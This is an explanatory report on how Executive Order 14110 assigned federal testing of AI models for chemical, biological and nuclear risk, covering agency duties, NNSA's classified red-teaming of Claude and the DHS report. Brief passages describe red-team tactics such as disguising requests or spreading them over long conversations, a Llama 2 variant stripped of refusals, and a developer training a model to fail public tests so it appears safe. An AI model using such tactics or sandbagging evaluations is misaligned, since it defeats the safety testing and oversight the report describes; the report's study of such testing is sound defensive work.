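# Executive Order 14110 and federal testing of AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear risk

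## What the 2023 order told each agency to do

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Much of the order dealt with workers, civil rights, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. Section 4 dealt with safety and security, and several of its clauses concerned the danger that an AI model might help someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Those clauses required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models and the Department of Homeland Security to assess the danger and report on it to the President.

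The clauses addressed a problem of expertise. Private companies were training large general-purpose models and selling access to them, and a model good enough to help a chemistry student might also help a poisoner. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether it would. A model can fluently explain how to make a toxin or a bomb but get the critical step wrong, and only someone who knows which steps are hard will notice. Nearly everyone who knows this about nuclear weapons works for the government or its contractors, and may not lawfully share it with an AI company whose staff lack security clearances. Biological and chemical expertise is more widespread, but the government also holds much of the knowledge about turning it into weapons.

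The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined two testing terms that recur in its clauses. Red-teaming is structured testing for flaws, usually by a team that attacks the system as an adversary would, and often with the developer's help. A testbed is a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable" testing.

### Restricted Data and the three departments

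The Atomic Energy Act puts nuclear weapons information in its own legal category, Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry gives the statutory definition, which covers all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, about producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and about using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the information or moved it to another category.

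Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that Restricted Data, unlike most classified information, does not need an official's decision to classify it. Information that fits the definition is "born classified", even if the government does not own it. Congress adopted this approach in 1946, after it failed to find a workable line between basic atomic science and related technical information. The *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* describes the resulting system as based on statute and separate from the one that presidents run by executive order for other classified information. A President therefore cannot loosen the category by executive order, and Executive Order 14110 did not change it.

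The Department of Energy's current regulations are less absolute about new information than the phrase "born classified" suggests. Under *How is information initially determined to be RD?* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data (RD). The director considers, among other things, whether releasing it would help a foreign state or a terrorist build a weapon, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to. If a private party generated the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing and with a notice to the public. The regulation does not mention AI, but as written, it could cover a workable weapon design written out by a privately owned model.

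The same regulations presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, and that basic science, including chemistry, biology and medicine, is unclassified. An AI company can therefore assemble a biology test from textbooks and journals, but it needs cleared staff and secure systems to lawfully assemble an answer key for bomb design. The Act also gives the Department of Energy authority over Restricted Data across the government, so any other agency that wants to test a model on weapon design must follow the department's rules.

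The Department of Energy was well suited to the nuclear part of the work because its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security, and the department runs 17 national laboratories. Its *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), a statement published the day after the signing, traced the laboratories' AI work to the early 1960s and stressed that it served both open science and classified needs.

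Homeland Security's focus was prevention and response. The order named only its Secretary, but the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) wrote the resulting report. The Department of Commerce took part through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and had published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Commerce is the department that deals with companies, but it has no weapons programme from which to draw test questions.

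### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the President. According to Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), an order has legal force only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. In the leading case, from 1952, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize most of the country's steel mills. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that the President's duty to execute the laws makes him a lawmaker. A later President can generally revoke any order he disagrees with.

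Most of section 4 needed little legal support because it was a President telling his own departments what to work on. Such instructions bind officials only as long as the President insists on them, and they neither create statutes nor provide funding. Section 13 made the whole order subject to the appropriations that Congress provides. It also ruled out any right that an outsider could enforce in court, so nobody could have sued if the Department of Energy had ignored its deadline. But the order did set up a White House AI Council, which included the secretaries of Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce, to coordinate the work and see that it happened on time.

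The order invoked a statute, the Defense Production Act, to require private companies to report on their AI models. Richards describes the Act as letting the President put national defence contracts ahead of others and allocate materials. How far it covers information about AI models is open to question, and the order contains no argument on this.

According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, the administration relied on executive power because Congress could not agree on legislation, and the order gave understaffed agencies a set of roadmaps to carry out. That is a reasonable description of the CBRN clauses, which assigned work to existing staff.

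### The assignments and their dates

Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, another CRS report, counted more than 100 specific actions across the order for over 50 federal bodies. Section 4 accounted for 27 requirements. The order gave its deadlines as a number of days from signing, which the two analysts converted into calendar dates. The clauses that bear on CBRN risk are these:

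| Section | Who had to act | Task | Who was to receive the result | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Commerce, through NIST | Guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming; work on benchmarks; testing environments | No named recipient; the guidelines were for developers | July 26, 2024 |
| 4.1(b) | Energy | A plan for evaluation tools and testbeds; the tools; guardrails | No named recipient | July 26, 2024 |
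| 4.2(a) | Commerce | Require reports from developers of large models and owners of large computing clusters | The federal government | January 28, 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security | Evaluate the misuse of AI for CBRN threats; recommend oversight | The President | April 27, 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense | Contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity | The Secretary of Defense and four other officials | February 27, 2024 |
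| 4.7(a) | Chief Data Officer Council | Guidelines for security reviews of federal data | Federal agencies | July 26, 2024 |
| 4.7(b) | Federal agencies | Review their data and deal with the worst CBRN risks | No named recipient | January 22, 2025 |
| 4.8 | The national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy | A proposed national security memorandum on AI | The President | July 26, 2024 |

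The deadlines came in an odd sequence, with Homeland Security's assessment of the danger due 90 days before Energy's plan for the tools to measure it. Unless Energy finished early, Homeland Security would have to base its report on expert opinion, tests that companies and outside evaluators had already run, and any tools the laboratories already had.

### Energy's clause, section 4.1(b)

Section 4.1(b) required the Secretary of Energy to develop a plan for the department's evaluation tools and testbeds, and to implement it "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". The condition applied only to implementation, so the department would have complied if it had written a sound plan by July 26, 2024 and then found no money to carry it out. Harris and Jaikaran's table leaves out the condition and lists the task as developing and implementing a plan by that date, which makes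 the duty look firmer than it was. The drafters also told Energy, twice in one paragraph, to use existing solutions, though with nine months and no new funds it could have done little else.

At a minimum, the clause required Energy to develop tools to evaluate whether a model's outputs might represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. (A nonproliferation threat is, roughly, help for a country or group trying to acquire nuclear weapons.) The list omits radiological weapons, the "R" in CBRN, though they appear in Homeland Security's assignment. Energy also had to develop "model guardrails", which the order didn't define. In ordinary use, the term covers measures to reduce such risks, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs.

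The order required Energy's tools to be capable of assessing "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. This was sensible, because a test written for the models of 2023 would have been of little use by the time Energy had built a facility to run it in. It was also difficult. If current models already answer every question, the test gives no warning about the next model, so testers need questions that current models can't yet answer and have to keep replacing them. The order did not define "near-term extrapolations" or set a horizon in months or computing power, so Energy could decide for itself how far ahead to look.

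Energy also had to do the work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats", and Homeland Security's clause carries nearly the same restriction. The restriction is there because testers must draw out the most help a model can give with a weapon, and the transcript of a successful test may contain part of a recipe. The Department of Energy also looks after the country's own nuclear arsenal. Its 2023 statement mentioned El Capitan, a supercomputer then under construction for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, funded by the nuclear security mission and intended mainly for NNSA's stockpile programme. On paper, the word "solely" kept the testing of AI models separate from that kind of work, but it restricted only the purpose of the testing, and section 4.1(b) did not appoint anyone to check compliance.

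The order gave the Department of Energy no power to demand a model from anyone. It told the Secretary to consult private AI laboratories, universities, civil society groups and outside evaluators "as appropriate", but consultation is voluntary on both sides. In practice, the department could test only models that developers chose to share, models it could use on the same terms as any customer, and models whose weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) anyone could download. Customer access is a poor basis for this kind of test because the developer's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do.

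Energy also had no duty to publish. The clause required no report, public or otherwise, and named no recipient for the Secretary's plan, so the public would learn only what Energy chose to release about testing AI for weapons risks. By contrast, Section 5.2(g) of the same order required the Secretary to issue "a public report" on how AI could improve the electric grid.

The order defines a testbed as equipped for "transparent" testing, but testing AI models for nuclear risk can be transparent only to people with clearances. The order does not address this mild conflict, and section 4.1(b) does not mention Restricted Data or classification.

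### Homeland Security's clause, section 4.4(a)(i)

The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and to consider how AI might help counter them. The Secretary had to consult the Secretary of Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The order also called for advice from experts at the Department of Energy, AI companies, universities and third-party evaluators.

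The report to the President had to describe the progress of this work and assess which types of AI model might present CBRN risks to the United States. It also had to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication or use of such models, including requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails. These recommendations could cover companies that were still training a model and had no product yet, as well as developers who give their model weights away. The clause gave Homeland Security no authority to restrict a model, only to recommend measures, and did not instruct it to build a testing facility.

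Energy's staff seem to have been unsure who was in charge. In its statement of October 31, the Department of Energy wrote that it and OSTP would evaluate the potential for misuse "in consultation with the Department of Homeland Security", whereas the order told Homeland Security to lead the evaluation and consult the other two. The error did no legal harm, and the same statement listed the task among those in which Energy would be a partner to others, but it shows how closely related the two departments' assignments were. Energy was to find out what models could do, Homeland Security was to assess how much that mattered, and neither could do its part well without the other.

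The President was the report's only named recipient, and section 4.4(a)(i) neither required nor forbade a public version. By contrast, other parts of section 4 required the Treasury to issue a public report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, and the Commerce Department to hold a public consultation on models with freely available weights.

### The emphasis on biology

Section 4.4 covers all four kinds of weapon, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It required the Secretary of Defense to commission a study on biology alone from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government. The Academies were to assess how AI can increase biosecurity risks, with attention to generative models trained on biological data. They were also to consider whether the government's datasets on pathogens could make such models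 more dangerous, and how AI could reduce biological risks. The February deadline was for signing the contract. The order set no date for the study, although the table in Harris and Jaikaran reads as if it were also due by then.

Section 4.4(b) dealt with the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA. Someone who has designed a dangerous genetic sequence on a computer still needs the physical material, which companies sell to order. OSTP had until April 27, 2024 to establish a framework encouraging those companies to screen their orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require, as a condition of funding, that recipients buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Homeland Security had to develop a way to stress-test the screening and report the results each year.

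The order does not explain why biology came first. A likely reason is that the basic science of biology is open and the materials are on sale, while nuclear weapons need special material that governments guard closely and design information that is secret by statute.

### Commerce and the companies

Section 4.1(a) gave Commerce several assignments that bore on CBRN risk. NIST was to write guidelines that developers could use to red-team their own models, and to launch an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the examples. It was also to help make testing environments such as testbeds available, in coordination with Energy and the National Science Foundation. An adjoining clause gave Energy the lead on testbeds of its own, and the order did not say where one job ended and the other began. The guidelines excluded AI that forms part of a national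 security system, which broadly means military and intelligence computing.

Section 4.2(a) was the only one of these clauses that put a duty on companies. Commerce had 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning patterns from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's first example is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The other examples are powerful automated hacking and evading human control.

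A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. A tester deciding whether a model qualifies therefore has to look at what it could do with the safeguards off, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks those abilities.

The definition is also somewhat circular as a basis for regulation, because whether a model counts depends on its weapons-relevant abilities, and in October 2023 Energy had yet to plan the tools for measuring them. The drafters used the amount of computing in training as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, in consultation with Energy and others, the reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Harris and Jaikaran cite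 researchers' estimates that no model had yet reached the general threshold, though OpenAI's GPT-4 was just below it.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and met a condition on networking speed. Running constantly at that rate, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum rate, but the two thresholds were plainly related.

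Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on certain subjects, which included biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors but not chemical or nuclear weapons. Because this interim rule covered only tests that a company "has conducted", a firm that had never tested its model for biological risk had no results to report. Section 4.2(a) did not require it to run the test or give the government access to the model.

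### Federal data and the national security memorandum

The government publishes large amounts of scientific data, which anyone could use to train a dangerous model. Section 4.7 told the Chief Data Officer Council, made up of senior data officials from across the agencies, to write guidelines for reviewing data before release, with CBRN weapons and autonomous cyberattacks in mind. The drafters recognised that a dataset that is harmless by itself may become dangerous when combined with others, so reviewers could not simply check files one at a time, and the task was much harder. Agencies then had 180 days to review everything in their data inventories and deal with the most serious CBRN risks. If the council met its deadline, the 180 days ended on January 22, 2025, in the same month as the revocation.

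Section 4.8 covered military and intelligence uses of AI, which NIST's red-teaming guidelines left out. It called for a proposed national security memorandum, a presidential directive to defence, intelligence and other agencies, within 270 days. The memorandum had to guide those agencies in adopting AI and direct continued action against foreign actors whose use of AI might threaten the United States or its allies. Section 4.8 did not mention CBRN weapons or require the memorandum to assign anyone to test AI models. Biden signed the memorandum, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024, about three months after the draft was due.

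## What the Department of Energy built

The Department of Energy's plan for evaluation tools and testbeds under section 4.1(b) was one of the order's 270-day actions, due on July 26, 2024. That day, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that agencies had reported completing all of the 270-day actions on schedule. It had made the same claim about the 180-day actions three months earlier, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024).

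Both announcements relied on the agencies' own accounts of their work. The Department of Energy could also truthfully report success with only a written plan, and it is unclear whether it ever released any of that plan's text. NIST, which had a deadline the same day, published a draft of its guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse AI models. Anyone who wants to know what the Department of Energy built has to work from its web page about testbeds, testimony to a Senate committee, and the announcements of two AI companies.

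### The testbeds

According to the Department of Energy's undated web page *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, seven of the 17 national laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds. These range from single processors to clusters of hundreds of computers. The department runs testbeds for open science, for classified data, and for controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts even though it is not secret. Outside researchers can apply to the host laboratory to use some testbeds, but others are available only through joint projects with federal agencies, universities or companies.

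Most of these testbeds are for testing new kinds of computer. A laboratory installs an unusual processor, often in partnership with the company that designed it, and its researchers find out which of their calculations run faster or use less power on it. The department says it tests different designs because no single one suits all the algorithms its laboratories use.

The page has nine hardware entries. Three cover graphics processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, which also power Energy's large supercomputers. Three more cover specialised AI machines from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Two cover chips that imitate neurons, SpiNNaker and Intel's Loihi, and the last covers a NextSilicon chip that can reconfigure itself to suit the program it is running. None of the entries mentions weapons or testing a model for dangerous abilities.

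The Department of Energy describes its testing of models in one four-sentence paragraph. It writes that its teams use the testbeds for red-teaming, that several other agencies have access to them, and that the risks under study include weapons of mass destruction and risks to public safety, the economy, society and cybersecurity. The paragraph names no model, laboratory, tool or result.

Seven is the number of laboratories with AI hardware, not the number that test models for weapons risk. The figure does not show that Energy did little testing, because classified work is unlikely to appear on a public web page and a team can question a language model without an experimental chip.

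Much of the hardware also predates the order. The Department of Energy says it has built testbeds for decades. *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, traces the use of graphics processors in supercomputers to Titan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee put into service in 2012. Oak Ridge also opened a Center for AI Security Research in 2023, with nuclear nonproliferation among its subjects. The order had told the department to use existing solutions where it could, and it plainly did so for hardware.

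### How a laboratory red-team test works

Most details of the Department of Energy's tests are secret, but the law on classified information and published advice from biosecurity experts show how such a test has to be run.

The laboratory's experts first need a way to question the model freely. If their questions are unclassified, they can use an ordinary connection to the developer's servers. If the questions contain Restricted Data, sending them to those servers would disclose it to the company, so the model has to run on a classified system, either at the laboratory or at a cloud provider with cleared facilities. That is simple for a model whose weights anyone can download, but harder for a commercial model because the developer guards the weights closely. A testbed is useful here, and the Department of Energy describes its own as a neutral platform that can hold sensitive data and handle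 large AI computations.

Next, the experts write their questions. A good question is about a step that they know is difficult and that open sources omit or get wrong. A request for a complete weapon is less informative, because the model may refuse or write a confident essay containing only information found in a library. Testers also vary their approach, and might ask plainly, present the request as part of a harmless project, or spread it over a long conversation.

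Ideally they test the model both with and without its safeguards, because the results can differ greatly. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) cite Llama 2, which Meta released with open weights, in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science*, advice to the Department of Energy from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A version of Llama 2 modified to remove its refusals was significantly more likely than the original to provide information on biological weapons.

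Outsiders can't grade the answers, because the experts must compare each one with what the government knows and decide whether it is right, wrong, or close enough to help. Hanke and colleagues warn that so few people can do this for biological weapons that testing may be difficult. A careful grader also checks whether a search engine would have given the same help, to avoid treating a model as a threat for repeating what is in an encyclopaedia. The grades themselves are sensitive, because a harmless page of guesses about a weapon may become dangerous once an expert marks one of them correct.

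Finally, the laboratory reports to the developer. Most of the developer's engineers lack clearances, so they can't see the marked answers. They may learn only that the model is too helpful on a certain class of question, and then have to fix the fault without seeing an example. They can add guardrails or decide that no change is needed. The laboratory can then ask its questions again if the developer agrees.

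### NNSA's tests of Claude

The best-documented testing is nuclear, and some of it began before the order. Helena Fu, who directed Energy's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, described it to senators on September 12, 2024. The transcript is in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). Fu testified that NNSA had worked on nuclear risk from AI since before Biden signed the order, and had been evaluating open and proprietary models "for some time now". It paired data scientists with nuclear and radiological specialists to compare the models' capabilities.

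So NNSA was looking at radiological risks, which section 4.1(b) did not list. Fu's account also suggests that the order did not start this work. At most, the order turned an existing NNSA effort into a presidential assignment with a deadline and a wider range of threats.

Fu was answering a question from Senator John Hoeven about how to measure AI. She had mentioned the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, and Hoeven objected that this was "just an input". Fu agreed that the measure was imperfect and offered NNSA's red-teaming as an example of work on better ones. This is a strong argument for Energy's tools, because an expert's test directly measures what a model can do with a question about plutonium. Computing power is easy to count but only indirectly related to that ability. But the expert's test is slow, depends on a few people, and produces results that few are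 allowed to read.

Anthropic's Claude is the only commercial model that NNSA is publicly known to have tested in this period. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published in November 2024, reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. The pilot was to run until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. It believed the pilot was the first time anyone had put a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) into a top secret environment.

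Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, confirmed the work and spoke of testing whether AI could generate outputs that might represent "nuclear or radiological risks", wording close to that of section 4.1(b). She did not disclose the results either. The public knows roughly when the test took place and on which models, but cannot tell from this whether Claude was dangerous.

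Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet to the public in March 2024, a month before the testing began, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. If the tests had shown that either model could provide dangerous information, customers would already have been using it. Testing after release can still improve the safeguards and the next model, but it can't be a condition of release.

The work continued after Trump revoked the order. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had developed a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts worrying conversations with Claude about nuclear matters from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary testing and that it had started using it on real conversations. NNSA had supplied a list of warning signs written so that Anthropic engineers without security clearances could use it. The list let the company build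 the classifier without seeing the secret results behind it.

The classifier is the clearest known example of what the order called a model guardrail, although it arrived seven months after the order was revoked. The 96% is the company's own figure from an early test, and it combines false alarms and missed cases, which have very different consequences. Students, engineers and patients ask about nuclear subjects far more often than weapon builders do, so even a low rate of false alarms could make the few dangerous conversations hard to find, while missing one could be serious. A good classifier makes misuse easier to catch, but it does not show that the underlying model lacks dangerous nuclear knowledge.

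### Biology and chemistry

The main known biological case is a partnership between OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, announced in July 2024, about two weeks before the Department of Energy's plan was due. They proposed to test whether GPT-4o, a model that could process images and speech as well as text, helped people carry out standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. The tasks were harmless, but served as a proxy for the practical skills that more dangerous work would also require.

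This design addressed a weakness of written tests. A model can answer exam questions about biology without being useful to someone whose cells keep dying. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by watching and by failing, and a model that can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of the bench might supply some of it. Testing this requires observing how well people work in a laboratory with the model's help. The announcement described a plan and gave no results, so it shows what Los Alamos meant to measure but not what the model could do.

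Los Alamos has a second, unrelated arrangement with OpenAI. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that the laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer to speed up national security research. This use of the models is not evidence that anyone at Los Alamos has tested them for biological risk.

Energy was still seeking advice on how to test for such risks after the White House had reported its plan complete. In September 2024 Fu's office published a request for information that asked, among other things, what considerations should inform the department's "ongoing" red-teaming and safety tests, particularly for CBRN risks. So tests were already under way, but the department apparently did not consider its methods settled.

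Hanke and colleagues replied in November with a four-step procedure, which they thought would also work for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks:

1. Decide which abilities of a model could contribute to a pandemic, with the help of scientific and policy experts, and keep looking for new ones.
2. Before testing, set measurable thresholds for those abilities, and link each threshold to a response.
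3. Test for the abilities before the model's release, with methods that others can repeat. These can include red-teaming, automated question sets, and controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't.
4. If a model crosses a threshold, apply the response. It might be a check on customers' identities, limits on access to the weights, removal of dangerous knowledge from the model, or a halt to its development.

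The second step is the most valuable because a tester who sees the results first will be tempted to set the threshold just above them, particularly if a company is waiting to release a product. The department was weakest at the fourth step. It could apply such measures to models it built or paid for, but under section 4.1(b) it could only recommend them to private developers.

The advice separates chatbots from biological AI models, which learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences and can propose new ones. The usual worry about a chatbot is that it will pass on to a novice what experts already know, so an expert can mark its answers. A biological model might propose something no expert has seen, leaving no known answer to check it against. Making the organism would test the proposal directly, but Hanke and colleagues reject this outright for pandemic-level abilities. They recommend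 safe proxies instead, such as testing whether a model can design changes that make a harmless microbe spread more easily. These proxies leave some uncertainty, because success or failure with a harmless microbe may not carry over to a dangerous one.

They also warned that a test can become a guide to misuse. A list of good questions about bioweapons gathers in one place the information that testers want to keep scarce, and a report of a successful test shows others how to get the same answers. If the questions are public, a developer could also train a model to do badly on them so that it appears safe. These risks make the third step harder, because methods that others can repeat are easiest to share when they are open. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method and keep the questions secret, though outsiders would then have to trust that the questions were good.

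Hanke and colleagues also wanted testers to look beyond single models. A chatbot might explain how to use a biological design model, whose output might then go to an automated laboratory, and testing any one of them alone would miss what they could do together. They also proposed a standing forum for companies, government and outside experts, in which some AI company staff would obtain security clearances and receive secret briefings. At a November 2023 meeting held by the Johns Hopkins center, companies had asked the government for clearer guidance on which biological risks to prioritize and how to test for them. The center was still recommending such guidance a year later.

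Less is publicly known about the Department of Energy's work on chemical risk than about its work on biological or nuclear risk. There seems to be no public chemical counterpart to the tests of Claude or the plan at Los Alamos. The department may have done chemical work in secret or as part of broader tests.

Nuclear testing advanced furthest, with named models, a classified setting and eventually a working safeguard, even though the order emphasized biology. This was probably because NNSA already had the experts and secure systems, knew the correct answers, and had begun before being told to. For biology, Energy's laboratories had plenty of scientists but no settled way to test models, and much of the relevant expertise lay outside the department.

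### The office, FASST and the money

The day after the order was signed, the Department of Energy promised to set up an office to coordinate its work on AI and other emerging technologies. This became the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which Fu directed and which covered AI, biotechnology, microelectronics and quantum science across all 17 laboratories. Fu was well placed to describe the testing of AI models for nuclear risk, but NNSA carried it out and her office only coordinated. She also told the committee that her department wanted to bring NNSA's experience to the AI Safety Institute. In October 2024, the department's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) announced an agreement to cooperate on testing.

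The Department of Energy's larger ambition was Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a programme it presented in July 2024. FASST was to assemble the department's scientific data for training AI, build bigger computers, develop models for physics, chemistry and biology, and apply them to science, energy and national security. Hanke and colleagues describe even its part on safe, secure and trustworthy AI as aimed mainly at building, training and validating advanced models for science. Das lists stronger stewardship of the nuclear stockpile among the programme's goals.

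FASST was therefore much broader than section 4.1(b), which had restricted Energy's evaluation work to guarding against threats. It might also have created some of the risks that the section was meant to measure, since a model trained on the best available biological data could be dangerous. Hanke and colleagues advised Energy not to let its resources be used for models likely to create pandemic-level risks without a formal risk-benefit assessment, and never to make such models public.

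Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (S. 4664; U.S. Senate, 2024) on July 10, 2024, to authorise FASST. The bill's findings cited section 4.1(b) as a reason to assign the work to Energy. It would have established the office in law and required a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems, in consultation with Homeland Security, Defense, Commerce and the intelligence agencies. Energy would have had to categorise the risks, starting with a model's ability to generate information at a given level of classification, to help produce nuclear weapons information, and to help produce CBRN threats.

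The bill would also have filled a gap in the order by requiring a yearly report to Congress on the programme's progress, findings and spending. Manchin's committee approved the bill with changes and reported it to the full Senate on November 21, 2024. The two versions differ most on money:

| Provision | Bill as introduced | Committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for FASST | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No amount |
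| AI research centres at the laboratories | At least eight, each with at least $30 million a year | At least eight, with no amount |
| New AI researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| Risks that Energy had to classify | Seven | Nine, with the additions of hacking and unforeseen risks |
| Counterintelligence checks on certain foreign visitors to laboratories | None | Added, with whatever sums are necessary |

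An authorisation would not itself have provided money, because Congress has to appropriate it separately, but the committee's version dropped even the target. Unsurprisingly, AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron had signed a letter supporting the bill, which would have had Energy buy a great deal of computing equipment. The House Science Committee (2024) posted a draft bill in September that also provided for testbeds, in this case for next-generation computing.

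S. 4664 did not become law before the Congress considering it ended in January 2025, so the department's work under section 4.1(b) never gained the statutory basis that would have let it outlast the order. The hardware was less dependent on the order because it belonged to older programmes with their own budgets. Das puts funding for the department's main advanced computing research programme at about $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2023, before the order was issued.

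According to CSIS, the 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, gave Energy $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to develop AI models with industry. The first version of S. 4664 would have authorised sixteen times as much for a single year. It is unclear how much Energy has spent on testing models for weapons risk.

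## The Homeland Security report and the National Academies study

The Department of Homeland Security assigned its report to the President to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which works to prevent and detect attacks with such weapons. In March 2024, Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary in charge, told a House subcommittee that this work included radiation detectors for ports and city police, air samplers that watch for biological attacks in more than 30 metropolitan areas, and training for local officials (Callahan, 2024, *Securing our Nation from WMDs*). Her staff knew about weapons but had to learn about AI models largely from other people.

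They also wrote the report while Congress was deciding whether to keep the office open. Callahan testified that CWMD lost 24 of its federal employees, about a tenth of them, between October 2023 and February 2024. She later cited the report on the Washington AI Network Podcast (2024) as proof of the office's value.

She said on the same podcast that her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, and to allies abroad, trade associations, think tanks and universities. According to FedScoop's *DHS official*, an interview with Callahan published in May 2024, her staff also consulted model evaluators and people from the Department of Energy. They then circulated their findings to the other agencies several times for comment.

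The order asked about all four kinds of weapon, but CWMD concentrated on chemical and biological ones. Callahan told FedScoop that chemical equations and biological recipes were already on the open internet, where AI models could learn from them, while nuclear research was often on closed or classified networks. CWMD also left nuclear threats to the Department of Energy because the department was preparing its own classified report on them. An Energy spokesperson confirmed that the work was under way. Section 4.1(b) had not asked Energy for a report, and Callahan did not say who had.

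The Department of Homeland Security (2024) announced on April 29 that it had submitted its report, but the press release's link to the report led only to a fact sheet. Callahan told FedScoop that the President's advisers had recommended publication. MeriTalk reported that the full 24-page report came out on Friday, June 21, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) gave the date as the following Monday.

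### What CWMD found

CWMD's main finding was that the spread of more capable AI tools "may lead to significant changes in the landscape of threats" to national security, as quoted in Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). The office expected publicly available tools to make it easier to learn what a chemical or biological weapon consists of, how to make it and how to deliver it. Callahan testified that the same tools also help trained scientists think up new agents and work out why an experiment has failed.

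On the podcast, she said that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and that the aim was to set standards before it did. She told FedScoop that people compared ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that later models might be more like a graduate student. She worried more about someone turning a design on a screen into a physical substance, a risk she thought was probably three to five years away.

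Lack of laboratory access remained an obstacle. CWMD warned, according to Nextgov, that "cloud labs", automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, could reduce it. A malicious customer might use one to make parts of a weapon without revealing who they were. Axios' *DHS*, a news story from the week of the release, reported that the office also recognised that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, invented facts, or relied on doubtful data. CWMD expected further development to make them more accurate.

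Its second finding concerned the developers. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* listed companies' varied approaches to safety and their "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats among the reasons for concern. Callahan said on the podcast that some companies had hired chemists and biologists, some had given the job to their ordinary security teams, and some had asked the government to examine their models. Reassuring results from different companies were therefore hard to compare.

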